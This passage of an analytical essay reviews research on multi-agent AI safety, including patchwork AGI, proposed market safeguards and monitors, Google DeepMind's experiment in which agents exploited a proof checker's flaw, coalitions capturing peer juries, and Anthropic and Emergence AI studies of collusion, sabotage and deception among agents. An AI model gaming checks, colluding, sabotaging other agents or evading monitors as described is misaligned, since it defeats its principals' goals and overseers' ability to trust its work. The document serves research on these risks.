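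Some of these differences make cascades smaller and others make them larger, so the model is not suited to predicting the size of a real one. But it does show that agents that look almost equally reliable in isolation can form networks with very different outcomes.

### Abilities and goals of a group

Emergent behaviour has no single source, unlike a cascade, which spreads a fault that one agent already had. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of ants that build a bridge for other ants to cross. Hammond and colleagues separate emergent capabilities from emergent goals, and the case for emergent capabilities is much stronger than the case for emergent goals.

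In an example from Google DeepMind's researchers, an orchestrator, Agent A, has to produce a financial report. It asks Agent B to search for news and company filings, Agent C to extract the figures, and Agent D to write and run code that analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results. Together the agents can do financial analysis that none of them could do alone, but anyone who knew what each agent could do would have predicted this. The worrying cases for safety are those in which nobody planned the combination or thought to look for it.

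Goals are harder to attribute to a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group, such as a company, can hold beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A small voting example shows how. Suppose that a business pays an invoice only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived, and three agents vote on each question separately:

| | Is the invoice genuine? | Have the goods arrived? | Would this agent pay? |
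|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | The business pays |

The business pays, although two of its three agents would have refused. The decision comes from the voting rule, and examining each agent's judgement would not explain it.

A group that makes a single odd payment is still far from having a goal, and jointly resisting shutdown, as the funders worry agents might, would take much more than a quirk of voting. A group could reasonably be said to have a goal if it kept steering towards the same result after someone replaced its members or blocked its usual methods. Companies pass this test, since they keep seeking profit after every original employee has left. It is an open question whether a loose network of AI agents would pass it.

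### General intelligence as a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main theoretical paper on the subject, suggests that AGI may first appear as a network of specialised agents, none of which has general ability by itself. This "patchwork AGI hypothesis", as the paper calls it, is an extreme case of emergent capabilities.

Tomašev and colleagues start from the unevenness of AI systems, which can solve hard scientific problems and then fail at something easy. Developers create specialists by adding tools and software that make a model better at one kind of work, often at the expense of others. Cost also encourages specialization, because a business won't pay for the most capable model to sort its invoices when a cheaper one is good enough. Shared protocols such as A2A then let the specialists find one another and pass work along.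 With enough specialists and good enough routing, the network could do any task that people routinely do. They call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" and compare it to a mature economy.

The change could be slow, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to agents. Its speed also depends on how cheaply businesses can connect agents to their existing work. People might even supply skills the agents lack. A network that set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow physical jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

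The safety problem is that nobody would be in charge of the patchwork. A company that builds one very capable model can test it, correct it and delay its release, but a patchwork has no developer or release date, and people might not recognise it when it arrived. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

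### The proposed safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation as four layers of protection, hoping that each will catch failures the others miss.

Market design comes first and contains the most original ideas. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment and reach the outside world only through monitored gates, and actions that affect real systems would need human approval. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would carry a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. An unalterable ledger would record what each agent did. Automatic contracts would release payment only when the work met agreed conditions, and an AI judge would assess work that a simple program can't evaluate. Firewalls would, for example, keep agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data,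 and circuit breakers would slow or stop trade in an emergency.

Several of the market rules use financial incentives. An agent adding to a shared database would pay a high fee for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information, because near-duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from sending millions of frivolous offers. For risky jobs, an agent would leave a deposit and lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. The deposit has to be large compared with the gain from cheating. If a fraud brings in $500 and the deposit is $1,000, cheating is still profitable on average when the chance of losing the deposit is below one half.

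The minimum standards for individual agents are more familiar. Each agent would have to resist attacks and malicious prompts, run in its own contained environment, leave a record that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person orders it to. Stopping an agent is harder in a group, because the overseer must also find and halt any work it has passed to other agents.

Overseers would monitor the whole market for sudden gains in the group's problem-solving ability, concentrations of computing power, and trading patterns that suggest collusion. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues want the exact levels to vary and remain secret. Specialist teams would attack groups of agents to find weaknesses, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct how a failure happened.

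Regulation would provide what a market can't provide for itself. Courts could treat a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which bears liability as one legal person. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Governments could prevent any group from accumulating too much power or computing capacity, and could coordinate their standards so that dangerous agents couldn't operate from places with weaker rules.

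Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures exist only as proposals. They add that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate. The largest difficulty is that most of the first layer needs a gatekeeper to run the directory of identities, collect the taxes and turn away agents that fail the tests. An owner who dislikes the rules can send an agent to trade elsewhere, and anyone who takes control of the central infrastructure can disable the safeguards or turn them against others. The joint funding call excludes solutions that need one party to govern every agent, so its grants are more likely to produce individual parts of this scheme than the whole.

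### How closely an agent economy touches the human one

The insulation in that scheme builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade, which need not be an experiment despite the name. The paper classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designed it, and emergent if it grew up as people adopted agents. Permeability is the degree to which events in the agent economy affect the human one, and vice versa.

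A research market that uses play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. If people give agents their credit cards and let them shop, the resulting market is emergent and fully permeable, so the agents have in effect joined the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people deliberately choose otherwise.

One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. In the paper's example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant gives way in exchange for some agent currency, which it later spends on a request its user cares about more. If nobody could exchange the currency for dollars, a collapse in its value would disrupt little beyond some holiday plans. But the same collapse could leave businesses unable to pay their staff if they could exchange the currency freely and kept their savings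 in it. Complete separation isn't practical, because an agent that can't affect anything outside its own market is useless.

No single company or user can set the permeability of the whole economy. Each shop gains by letting agents pay with real money, even if all the shops would be safer with a barrier. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a collective-action problem, and they cite the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as a warning about fast automated trading. They also expect agents to negotiate faster than people can follow. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, so weaker assistants could leave their owners steadily worse off. This risk makes the funding call's exclusion of unequal access harder to defend.

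The safeguards in Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* work best in a deliberately designed market with controlled access, but the company's *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that the market will emerge by accident, without those controls. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions more easily than the hidden workings of one model. This is plausible for a market that logs every transaction, but much less so for agents scattered across the open internet whose owners keep their records private.

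### Would a network come first?

The patchwork hypothesis rested partly on the weaknesses of single models, and that part soon became outdated. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model came close to the full range of human cognitive skills, and that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. A year later, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a network of specialists has fewer gaps to fill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, both at Google, had doubted even earlier that the gaps were decisive. They suggested in Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that AGI "may already be here" in the form of broadly capable models.

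A network that can pass any job to its best member can do whatever that member can do, apart from mistakes in the handover. It may be far more capable than its best member when the members have very different skills. But if one model is better than the others at almost everything, a sensible orchestrator will give it most of the work, and the network will consist mostly of copies of that model. The network could still be powerful because of the number and speed of those copies, but complementary skills would no longer explain its power.

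The argument from cost doesn't settle the order either. It gives a good reason to expect many cheap, specialised agents, but not to expect them to reach general ability before an expensive model does. In more recent work from Google DeepMind, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists coordination as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), also from Google DeepMind, argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on both the skills of each agent and thresholds in how well agents coordinate. That is close to the idea of a phase transition, but it concerns the effects of AGI rather than which form of AGI appears first.

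It therefore looks unlikely that only networks will have general ability for long. This weakens the fear that AGI will arrive unnoticed, since people watch the leading models closely. The rest of the theory is mostly unaffected, because miscoordination, conflict and collusion don't require weak agents, and very capable agents could do more damage through any of them. Tomašev and colleagues say that research on aligning groups of agents is needed whichever form of AGI comes first.

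### Do more agents add safety?

Agents can check one another's work, but adding checkers does little to make a group safer if they all miss the same faults. Suppose that each checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss just over 5 per cent of faults, about fifty times as many. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would barely change that figure. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that their four layers give robust protection only if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". Agents that run on the same model are likely to share blind spots, and agents from different companies may also share them if the companies trained them on similar data.

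Serious errors are also more likely in a larger group. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of introducing one, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error. Unless checking improves faster than the group grows, the larger group will be less safe.

The best evidence for mutual checking comes from inside single models. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers found that these models, without being trained to do so, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints, which question and correct one another. When they strengthened this pattern, they found that it helped to explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

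That is a good reason to think that argument improves reasoning. It is weaker evidence about safety in a system whose agents serve different principals, because the voices in one model all work on the same problem for the same principal. A shop's sales agent, for example, has no reason to point out an error in the shop's favour. Some agents may also attack the agents that oversee them, and Hammond and colleagues include a case study of such attacks happening unprompted. Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, in which some agents reported others for cheating, tests more directly whether agents check one another.

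### Societies of agents, hopeful and otherwise

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, start from the same idea as the patchwork hypothesis but are much more hopeful about its consequences. Their essay, which Google DeepMind's in-house institute published in September, proposes that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. They compare this to the great transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms, and describe those transitions as highly social. The word "symbiotic" is related to symbiogenesis, in which several organisms combine into a new form of life. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes symbiogenesis as an alternative to the usual stories in which AI either dominates people or only serves them.

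In the commentary *Agent networks*, Australian technology adviser Neely (2026) says the essay locates the intelligence of such a network in its rules, procedures and feedback more than in any one agent. The essay also claims that well-organised groups of models can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model.

James Evans and two of the essay's authors had already worked out the consequences for safety. They compare the usual method of alignment, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's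 hiring system for discrimination, and AI systems in different branches of government would keep one another in check.

Bariach and Law also want institutions, but point out how few exist for agents. Among people, reputation, law and social norms give even selfish individuals reasons for restraint. Bariach and Law compare the agents' situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which there is no common authority and nobody can rely on anyone else to behave well. They accept that safer agents generally make the environment safer, but argue that good agents alone can't make it safe, because some agents will always have different values, or none.

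The two sides disagree less about what would make a society of agents safe than about whether anyone will build those safeguards in time. The hopeful side has given few reasons to expect that anyone will. Evans and colleagues themselves imagine financial regulators relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI trading systems, a fair example of institutions falling behind. The biological comparison is also weaker than it looks. People know about the great transitions because they succeeded, while failed attempts at cooperation mostly left no descendants. The cells of a body also share nearly all their genes, so they prosper or die together. In that respect, a body resembles one company's team of agents much more than a market of agents working for rivals.

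Neely's objection is more practical. He accepts that a person, an AI or a mixture of both might fill a role equally well, but he insists that a named person must answer for the system as a whole. A business can appoint such a person for its own agents, but a network that spans hundreds of businesses has no one to appoint them. Tomašev and colleagues offer corporate law as a model, but it would not easily solve this problem. A corporation has a registered address, directors and assets that a court can seize, while a group of agents formed for an afternoon to complete one job may have none of these.

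## Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, bears directly on whether agents will check one another. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues put 100 agents to work on a shared set of mathematical problems. Partway through, some of the agents began to cheat, and others tried to stop them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the team wanted to see how a large group collaborates and did not set out to test for cheating. This makes it harder to dismiss the cheating as staged, but a run designed for another purpose is also poorly suited to showing what caused it.

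### The task and the rules

Every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had the same weights (the numbers set during training) and the same core instructions. They differed in their mathematical personas, which were randomly assigned. The instructions described the agents as peers at a scientific conference. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment.

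The agents had to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The problems ranged from easy exercises through classical theorems to open questions, such as whether any Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) has a repeated prime factor.

The agents could post on a public bulletin board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the system added the file to the library. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that the agents also had a private address for reporting bugs and grievances.

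Two rules turned out to be very important. The first banned cheating. Proofs had to be "mathematically genuine", and the agents were warned that the system would detect any attempt to get round the checker and award no credit. The second closed each problem permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so the agents were competing for credit while they were meant to be collaborating.

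### How the cheating spread

The checker was weaker than the warning implied. It searched each file for forbidden commands, compared the theorem's text with the original, and confirmed that Lean accepted the file, but it did not check whether the theorem still meant the same thing. Similarly, if an exam asked for a proof that every number in a list is even but let candidates define the terms, a candidate could define "even" as "greater than zero" and prove that instead. The question's wording would be unchanged, and every step of the proof would be valid.

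The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the group had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. An agent named prover-theta then got stuck on a smaller fault in how the checker read answers. It worked around that fault, soon found the larger flaw, and recorded the method in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. By 12:43 the group had "solved" the other 34 problems, in 27 minutes by the researchers' count. These solutions came every 48 seconds on average, compared with every minute and a half for the honest proofs, even though the remaining problems presumably included the hardest.

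The exploit spread mainly through the library, which automatically stored fake proofs alongside real ones. Agents looking for good techniques found the fakes, worked out how they functioned and copied the method into their own notes. Later the exploit also spread through messages. In the simple cascade model described earlier, each faulty agent passed its fault to at most ten others, but here a single accepted file was open to the other 99 agents at once. The resistance did not stop the cascade, which ended when there were no problems left to steal. The run therefore does not show how many agents would have joined in if there had been 500 problems instead of 71.

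### What the percentages count

Press reports give the results as percentages, and since there were 100 agents, each percentage point is one agent. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Disregarded the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use the flaw and opposed the cheating in some way |
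| Unaware solvers | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The headline figure of 14 per cent combines the exploiters and the converts. It is a poor measure of how readily these agents cheat, because 62 of the 100 never faced the choice. Of the 38 that knew about the flaw, 14 (37 per cent) used it and 24 (63 per cent) refused. Both rates are much higher than the usual figures, which are percentages of all 100 agents. The count of 62 reflects how fast the problems disappeared and is not evidence of how honest those agents would have been.

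The figure of 24 covers agents that warned their peers, posted in public, stopped work, filed bug reports or proposed repairs, not only those that complained to the organisers. Some agents that used the exploit also reported it. Clark names two, prover-zeta and prover-iota, that submitted technical descriptions of the flaw. The four groups add up to exactly 100, which is a little odd because it leaves no place for an agent that noticed the fraud and quietly carried on with its own work. Either no agent did this, or the categories are broad enough to include such agents.

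The 100 agents also can't be treated as 100 separate observations, because they read one another's files. A chance event early in the run affects all the agents after it. If an agent inclined to refuse had found the flaw first, for example, it might have reported the flaw privately and left nothing in the library for others to copy. The whole run is therefore the better unit of evidence. tbreak reports that the split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred across independent runs, which supports the general pattern. The exact shares are less well supported, because tbreak doesn't give the number of runs or say how far the percentages varied.

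### Why some agents changed sides

The five converts are the most informative group because their conduct changed as they watched the others. Prover-mu took the threat of zero credit seriously at first, but after it saw fake proofs enter the library without penalty, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" and gave up after they repeatedly took the problems it was working on. As the supply of problems shrank, another agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

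The scoring rule made this a sensible way to win credit. Every remaining problem was gone within 27 minutes, so an honest proof that took half an hour could not be first. This is a social dilemma like that of the ticket-buying agents described earlier, except that here all the agents worked for the same organisation. A single owner can give its agents conflicting goals if its scoring system makes them compete.

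There is some evidence that peers also influence agents outside this experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that took part in a real cyberattack, one of which reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". However, an agent's written explanation does not prove what caused its behaviour. Repeating the run without the rule that closed each problem would be a better test, because it would show whether the converts stayed honest.

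Another useful comparison would be 100 agents working alone with the same faulty checker. Some would presumably find and use the flaw, and the group could not be the cause of that share of the cheating. The nine exploiters may well have been agents of this kind, which only needed to learn that the flaw existed. The group clearly added speed, since one discovery became available to all, and pressure, which appears to have changed the behaviour of five agents. Testing one agent at a time would have missed both effects, though they fall short of showing a collective with a will of its own.

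Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions. Clark writes that agents "really, really, really want" to find easy ways to cheat, but most of those that could have cheated refused. The Next Web concludes that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the whistleblowers. Measuring the instruction's effect would require running the experiment without it.

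### Why the protests failed

The whistleblowers protested in several ways but did not save any of the problems. Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that "we have been swindled", filed reports demanding disqualifications and announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity returned. Prover-rho built a test file to confirm the flaw, declined to submit a fake proof, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems.

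The immediate reason was that the agents sent their complaints to an address they believed reached the organisers, but the researchers read the messages only after the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever had submitted it themselves. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that enough agents objected but none had the power to act.

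Some of the protests may have helped the cheats. Under the closing rule, an agent that stopped work in protest left more problems for its opponents, and one that quit also took away an auditor. An agent that publicly warns honest agents that something is wrong also reveals to undecided ones that a shortcut exists. If nobody responds to the warning, the undecided agents have more reason to believe that cheating won't be punished.

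A complaint channel is still worth having. Several agents proposed a sound repair, checking that each proof matched the original statement, and the messages gave the researchers a record of what had gone wrong. But someone with authority has to act on complaints in time, and an organiser who checked the inbox once an hour could easily have missed the whole episode. For failures this fast, complaints would have to trigger an automatic response, such as a hold on any proof that several agents dispute. Dishonest agents could use this to block honest work, so the system would also need a way to judge complaints.

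The agent Prover-phi wrote that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also reports that nobody had set out to test for cheating. Even if the guess was wrong, an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work. If many of the whistleblowers had the same suspicion, 24 is too high an estimate of how many would object elsewhere.

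### Better checks or better institutions?

Paglieri and colleagues do not think a better checker is the answer, because cheating agents would look for a new flaw after each repair, and they are faster and more persistent than those making the repairs. They prefer to treat the library as a commons, a resource that many parties share and any of them can spoil. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after such resources, and the researchers borrow several of her remedies: penalties that grow with repeated offences, a procedure for settling disputes, and a say for participants in making the rules.

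The objection about the checker is a good one when applied to the researchers' own experiment. Mathematics is one of the few fields in which a machine can verify a finished piece of work completely, and a checker that compared the meaning of each theorem with the original would have stopped this exploit. The researchers' argument is stronger for ordinary work, where someone has to exercise judgement because no program can fully verify that a market report is balanced or that a description of a washing machine isn't misleading.

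They also argue for keeping the agents' communication open, because the channels that carried the exploit also let honest agents discover it. Without communication, Prover-theta could still have cheated, but the others would have had to find the flaw for themselves, so The Next Web is only partly right that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. The stronger reason for open channels is that agents without any sometimes build hidden ones, while an overseer can read a public board.

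### What happened when the agents could punish

A second Google DeepMind paper, "AI Agents Can Self-Govern", posted on 4 December 2026, tested the proposed remedy. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again used 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures, this time mostly with the newer models Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. They ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

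When the agents had no powers of enforcement, between 44 and 50 per cent of all proofs were fraudulent. In the first experiment, a similar share of problems, 34 of 71 (48 per cent), ended with fake proofs. Agents with those powers retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents, without specific instructions to monitor one another. This is much better evidence for the institutional argument than the first paper's, because the researchers varied whether the agents could punish.

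The remedy broke down when a dishonest coalition made up about half the group. The coalition could take over the juries of peers that decided on penalties and use them to remove honest agents. If five randomly chosen agents decided each case by majority vote, a coalition with 14 per cent of the population would control about 2 per cent of juries. At 30 per cent it would control about 16 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would control half. Larger juries would protect honest agents from a minority coalition, but not from one that makes up half the population.

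Expulsions make the problem worse. If a coalition of 50 agents expels ten of the 50 honest ones, it makes up 50 of the remaining 90, and its chance of controlling the next jury of five rises to about 60 per cent. EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted such takeovers better. Both require someone to decide which agents are independent enough to serve.

The perfect record against smaller groups of cheats should also be treated with some caution, because a fake proof is unusually easy to expose. Any juror can test the file and see what is wrong with it. Jurors deciding whether a sales agent had exaggerated would disagree more often and would probably punish some innocent agents.

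Agents may also be reluctant to use their powers. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, describes a simulated fishery in which agents write their own laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, self-rule raised the community's chance of surviving with nobody starving, from 52.5 to 75 per cent. When there was too little for everyone, self-rule was not enough, partly because the agents drafted laws to remove members and then often voted them down. The same law passed 8 per cent of the time if a preview immediately named the agent it would exile, and 55 per cent if the removal came only in a future crisis. Exiling a hungry neighbour is different from expelling a cheat, but the result suggests that a group's willingness to punish can depend heavily on how the choice is worded.

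### Why 100 copies do not stand for millions of agents

The first experiment partly answers two of the funding call's questions. On the science of agent networks, it documents a case in which a fault spread through frontier agents with real tools, and in which identical models ended up in opposing camps. It doesn't show how to predict such an event. Researchers would have to vary the number of agents, their access to the library or their readiness to copy one another until they found the point at which an exploit starts to spread instead of dying out. On oversight, the two papers together show that agents can detect and punish fraud if they have the means. But the first run used up its problems in 85 minutes, and the call is for testbeds in which agents interact over long periods.

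The experiment's findings are limited because it used only one model. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same skills and similar habits, so a trick that one of them invents is likely to make sense to the rest. The exploit might have spread more slowly among agents from several companies, because they might have found it harder to copy. But a mixed group might equally have included a model that cheated at every opportunity, or one that spotted fakes immediately. Adding more copies of Gemini would not show how a mixed group would behave. The proportion of whistleblowers also comes from one model under one set of instructions, and could be very different with another model.

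A larger gap is that all 100 agents had one principal, Google DeepMind, and their cheating harmed the party they worked for. In a real market, an owner may profit from its agent's cheating and tell the agent to keep quiet about it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that independent agents on the open internet do not form a society when they have no common rules and no way to settle disputes. Juries and graduated penalties require a platform that can impose them.

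The host of such a platform may itself be dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents belong to three organisations, one of which runs the platform, holds the only log and judges every accusation. That organisation exempts its own agents from the rules and deletes their offences from the log. At regular intervals, one of its agents also files a false report against another organisation's agent, which is penalised if the report succeeds. In Google DeepMind's first experiment, the host was negligent but did not take sides.

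Expulsion would also be a weaker punishment on the open internet, where an owner can replace an expelled agent as easily as one with a ruined rating. In Google DeepMind's simulation, an expelled agent could not return unless the researchers let it.

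## Other controlled experiments with groups of agents

Google DeepMind's two experiments used the company's own models on a single kind of task. Anthropic has run smaller groups on several kinds of work and compared older Claude models with newer ones. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers about ten experiments. Some had hundreds of trials per model, but others are little more than anecdotes.

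### How well do agents work together?

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They all had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21.

That comparison makes the group look better than it was, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. About half of its finds were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, which is a good reason to use both.

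Bug hunting suits a group because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work, but building a program together is harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and measured how many of their proposed code changes were merged into the shared version and how much the agents worked on one another's files. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes merged fell steeply as the group grew. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes merged.

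All the games went badly. Telling the agents which teams to form or making one of them chief executive had little effect on the results.

### Many agents with the same idea

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly produced a story called "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

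This is harmless in fiction but not when agents share a limited resource. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. As with the ticket-buying agents described earlier, the harm came from all of them acting the same way at once. Anthropic expects agents from different companies to vary more than these did, though still less than people would.

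Groups can also agree too soon. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two investments, and choose one. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 400 trials per model and a direct comparison with a single agent, this experiment is the strongest evidence in the collection that a group can do worse than its members.

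Agents can become both more sceptical and better at heeding the one colleague who knows the decisive fact, though making them more sceptical might also lead them to dismiss that colleague. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

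### Collusion and sabotage

To study collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk directly, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

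The private agreement is clearly collusion. The price matching is harder to interpret because honest competitors also match prices, and Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were. If they were well above cost, the agents were steadily overcharging, which a circuit breaker would miss.

The sabotage experiment reproduced an ordinary management mistake by giving three agents the same task without telling them about one another. The agents, all copies of one model, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They had four hours and enough access to lock one another out. With every model tested, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

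Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs the agents settled the conflict with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the two losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

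Anthropic did not test clearer instructions in any run. Telling the agents about one another, or telling them to ask a person when their work kept disappearing, would have shown how much of the sabotage came from missing information. Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or better individual alignment. That may be right, but its newest models did much better on several of these tests, and the experiments can't show which change in the models was responsible.

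### Emergence AI's five worlds

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, ran a longer experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. The agents could write blogs, pass laws, pay one another, steal, hit one another and burn down buildings. They died if they ran out of energy or if the town voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

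Only the underlying model differed between the worlds. Four worlds used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four.

| Model | Survivors in its own world | Crimes per 100 actions, own world | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed world | Confirmed deceptions, own world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
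| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never cast a vote, so they must have died from running out of energy. Three agents survived in the mixed world.

The press treated the results as a ranking. In Fortune, Angelo (2026) reported that Claude was the safest and that Grok had committed 180 crimes. Claude did less well on deception. In most of the confirmed cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's records showed that it had some. The Claude world had more confirmed cases than any other, though its agents also lived longer. Its 18 cases in 15 days come to 1.2 a day, and Grok's four in at most four days come to at least one a day, so agents in the two worlds may have been about equally dishonest.

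Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say that the broad outcomes were consistent. They don't say how many runs they did, and their detailed figures come from one representative run per world, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. heise's *Research simulation*, for example, gives more than 350 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper gives 237. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

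Their main conclusion is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, and the best evidence for this is Grok's crime rate, which was about a tenth as high in the mixed world. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and an agent surrounded by nine violent ones may retaliate more often. The evidence that badly behaved neighbours made Claude agents behave worse is much weaker, since it consists of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) says that Claude agents stayed honest on their own but behaved differently in mixed company. The paper's audit is evidence against a change in honesty, because none of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed world came from a Claude agent.

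### Were the agents only playing a part?

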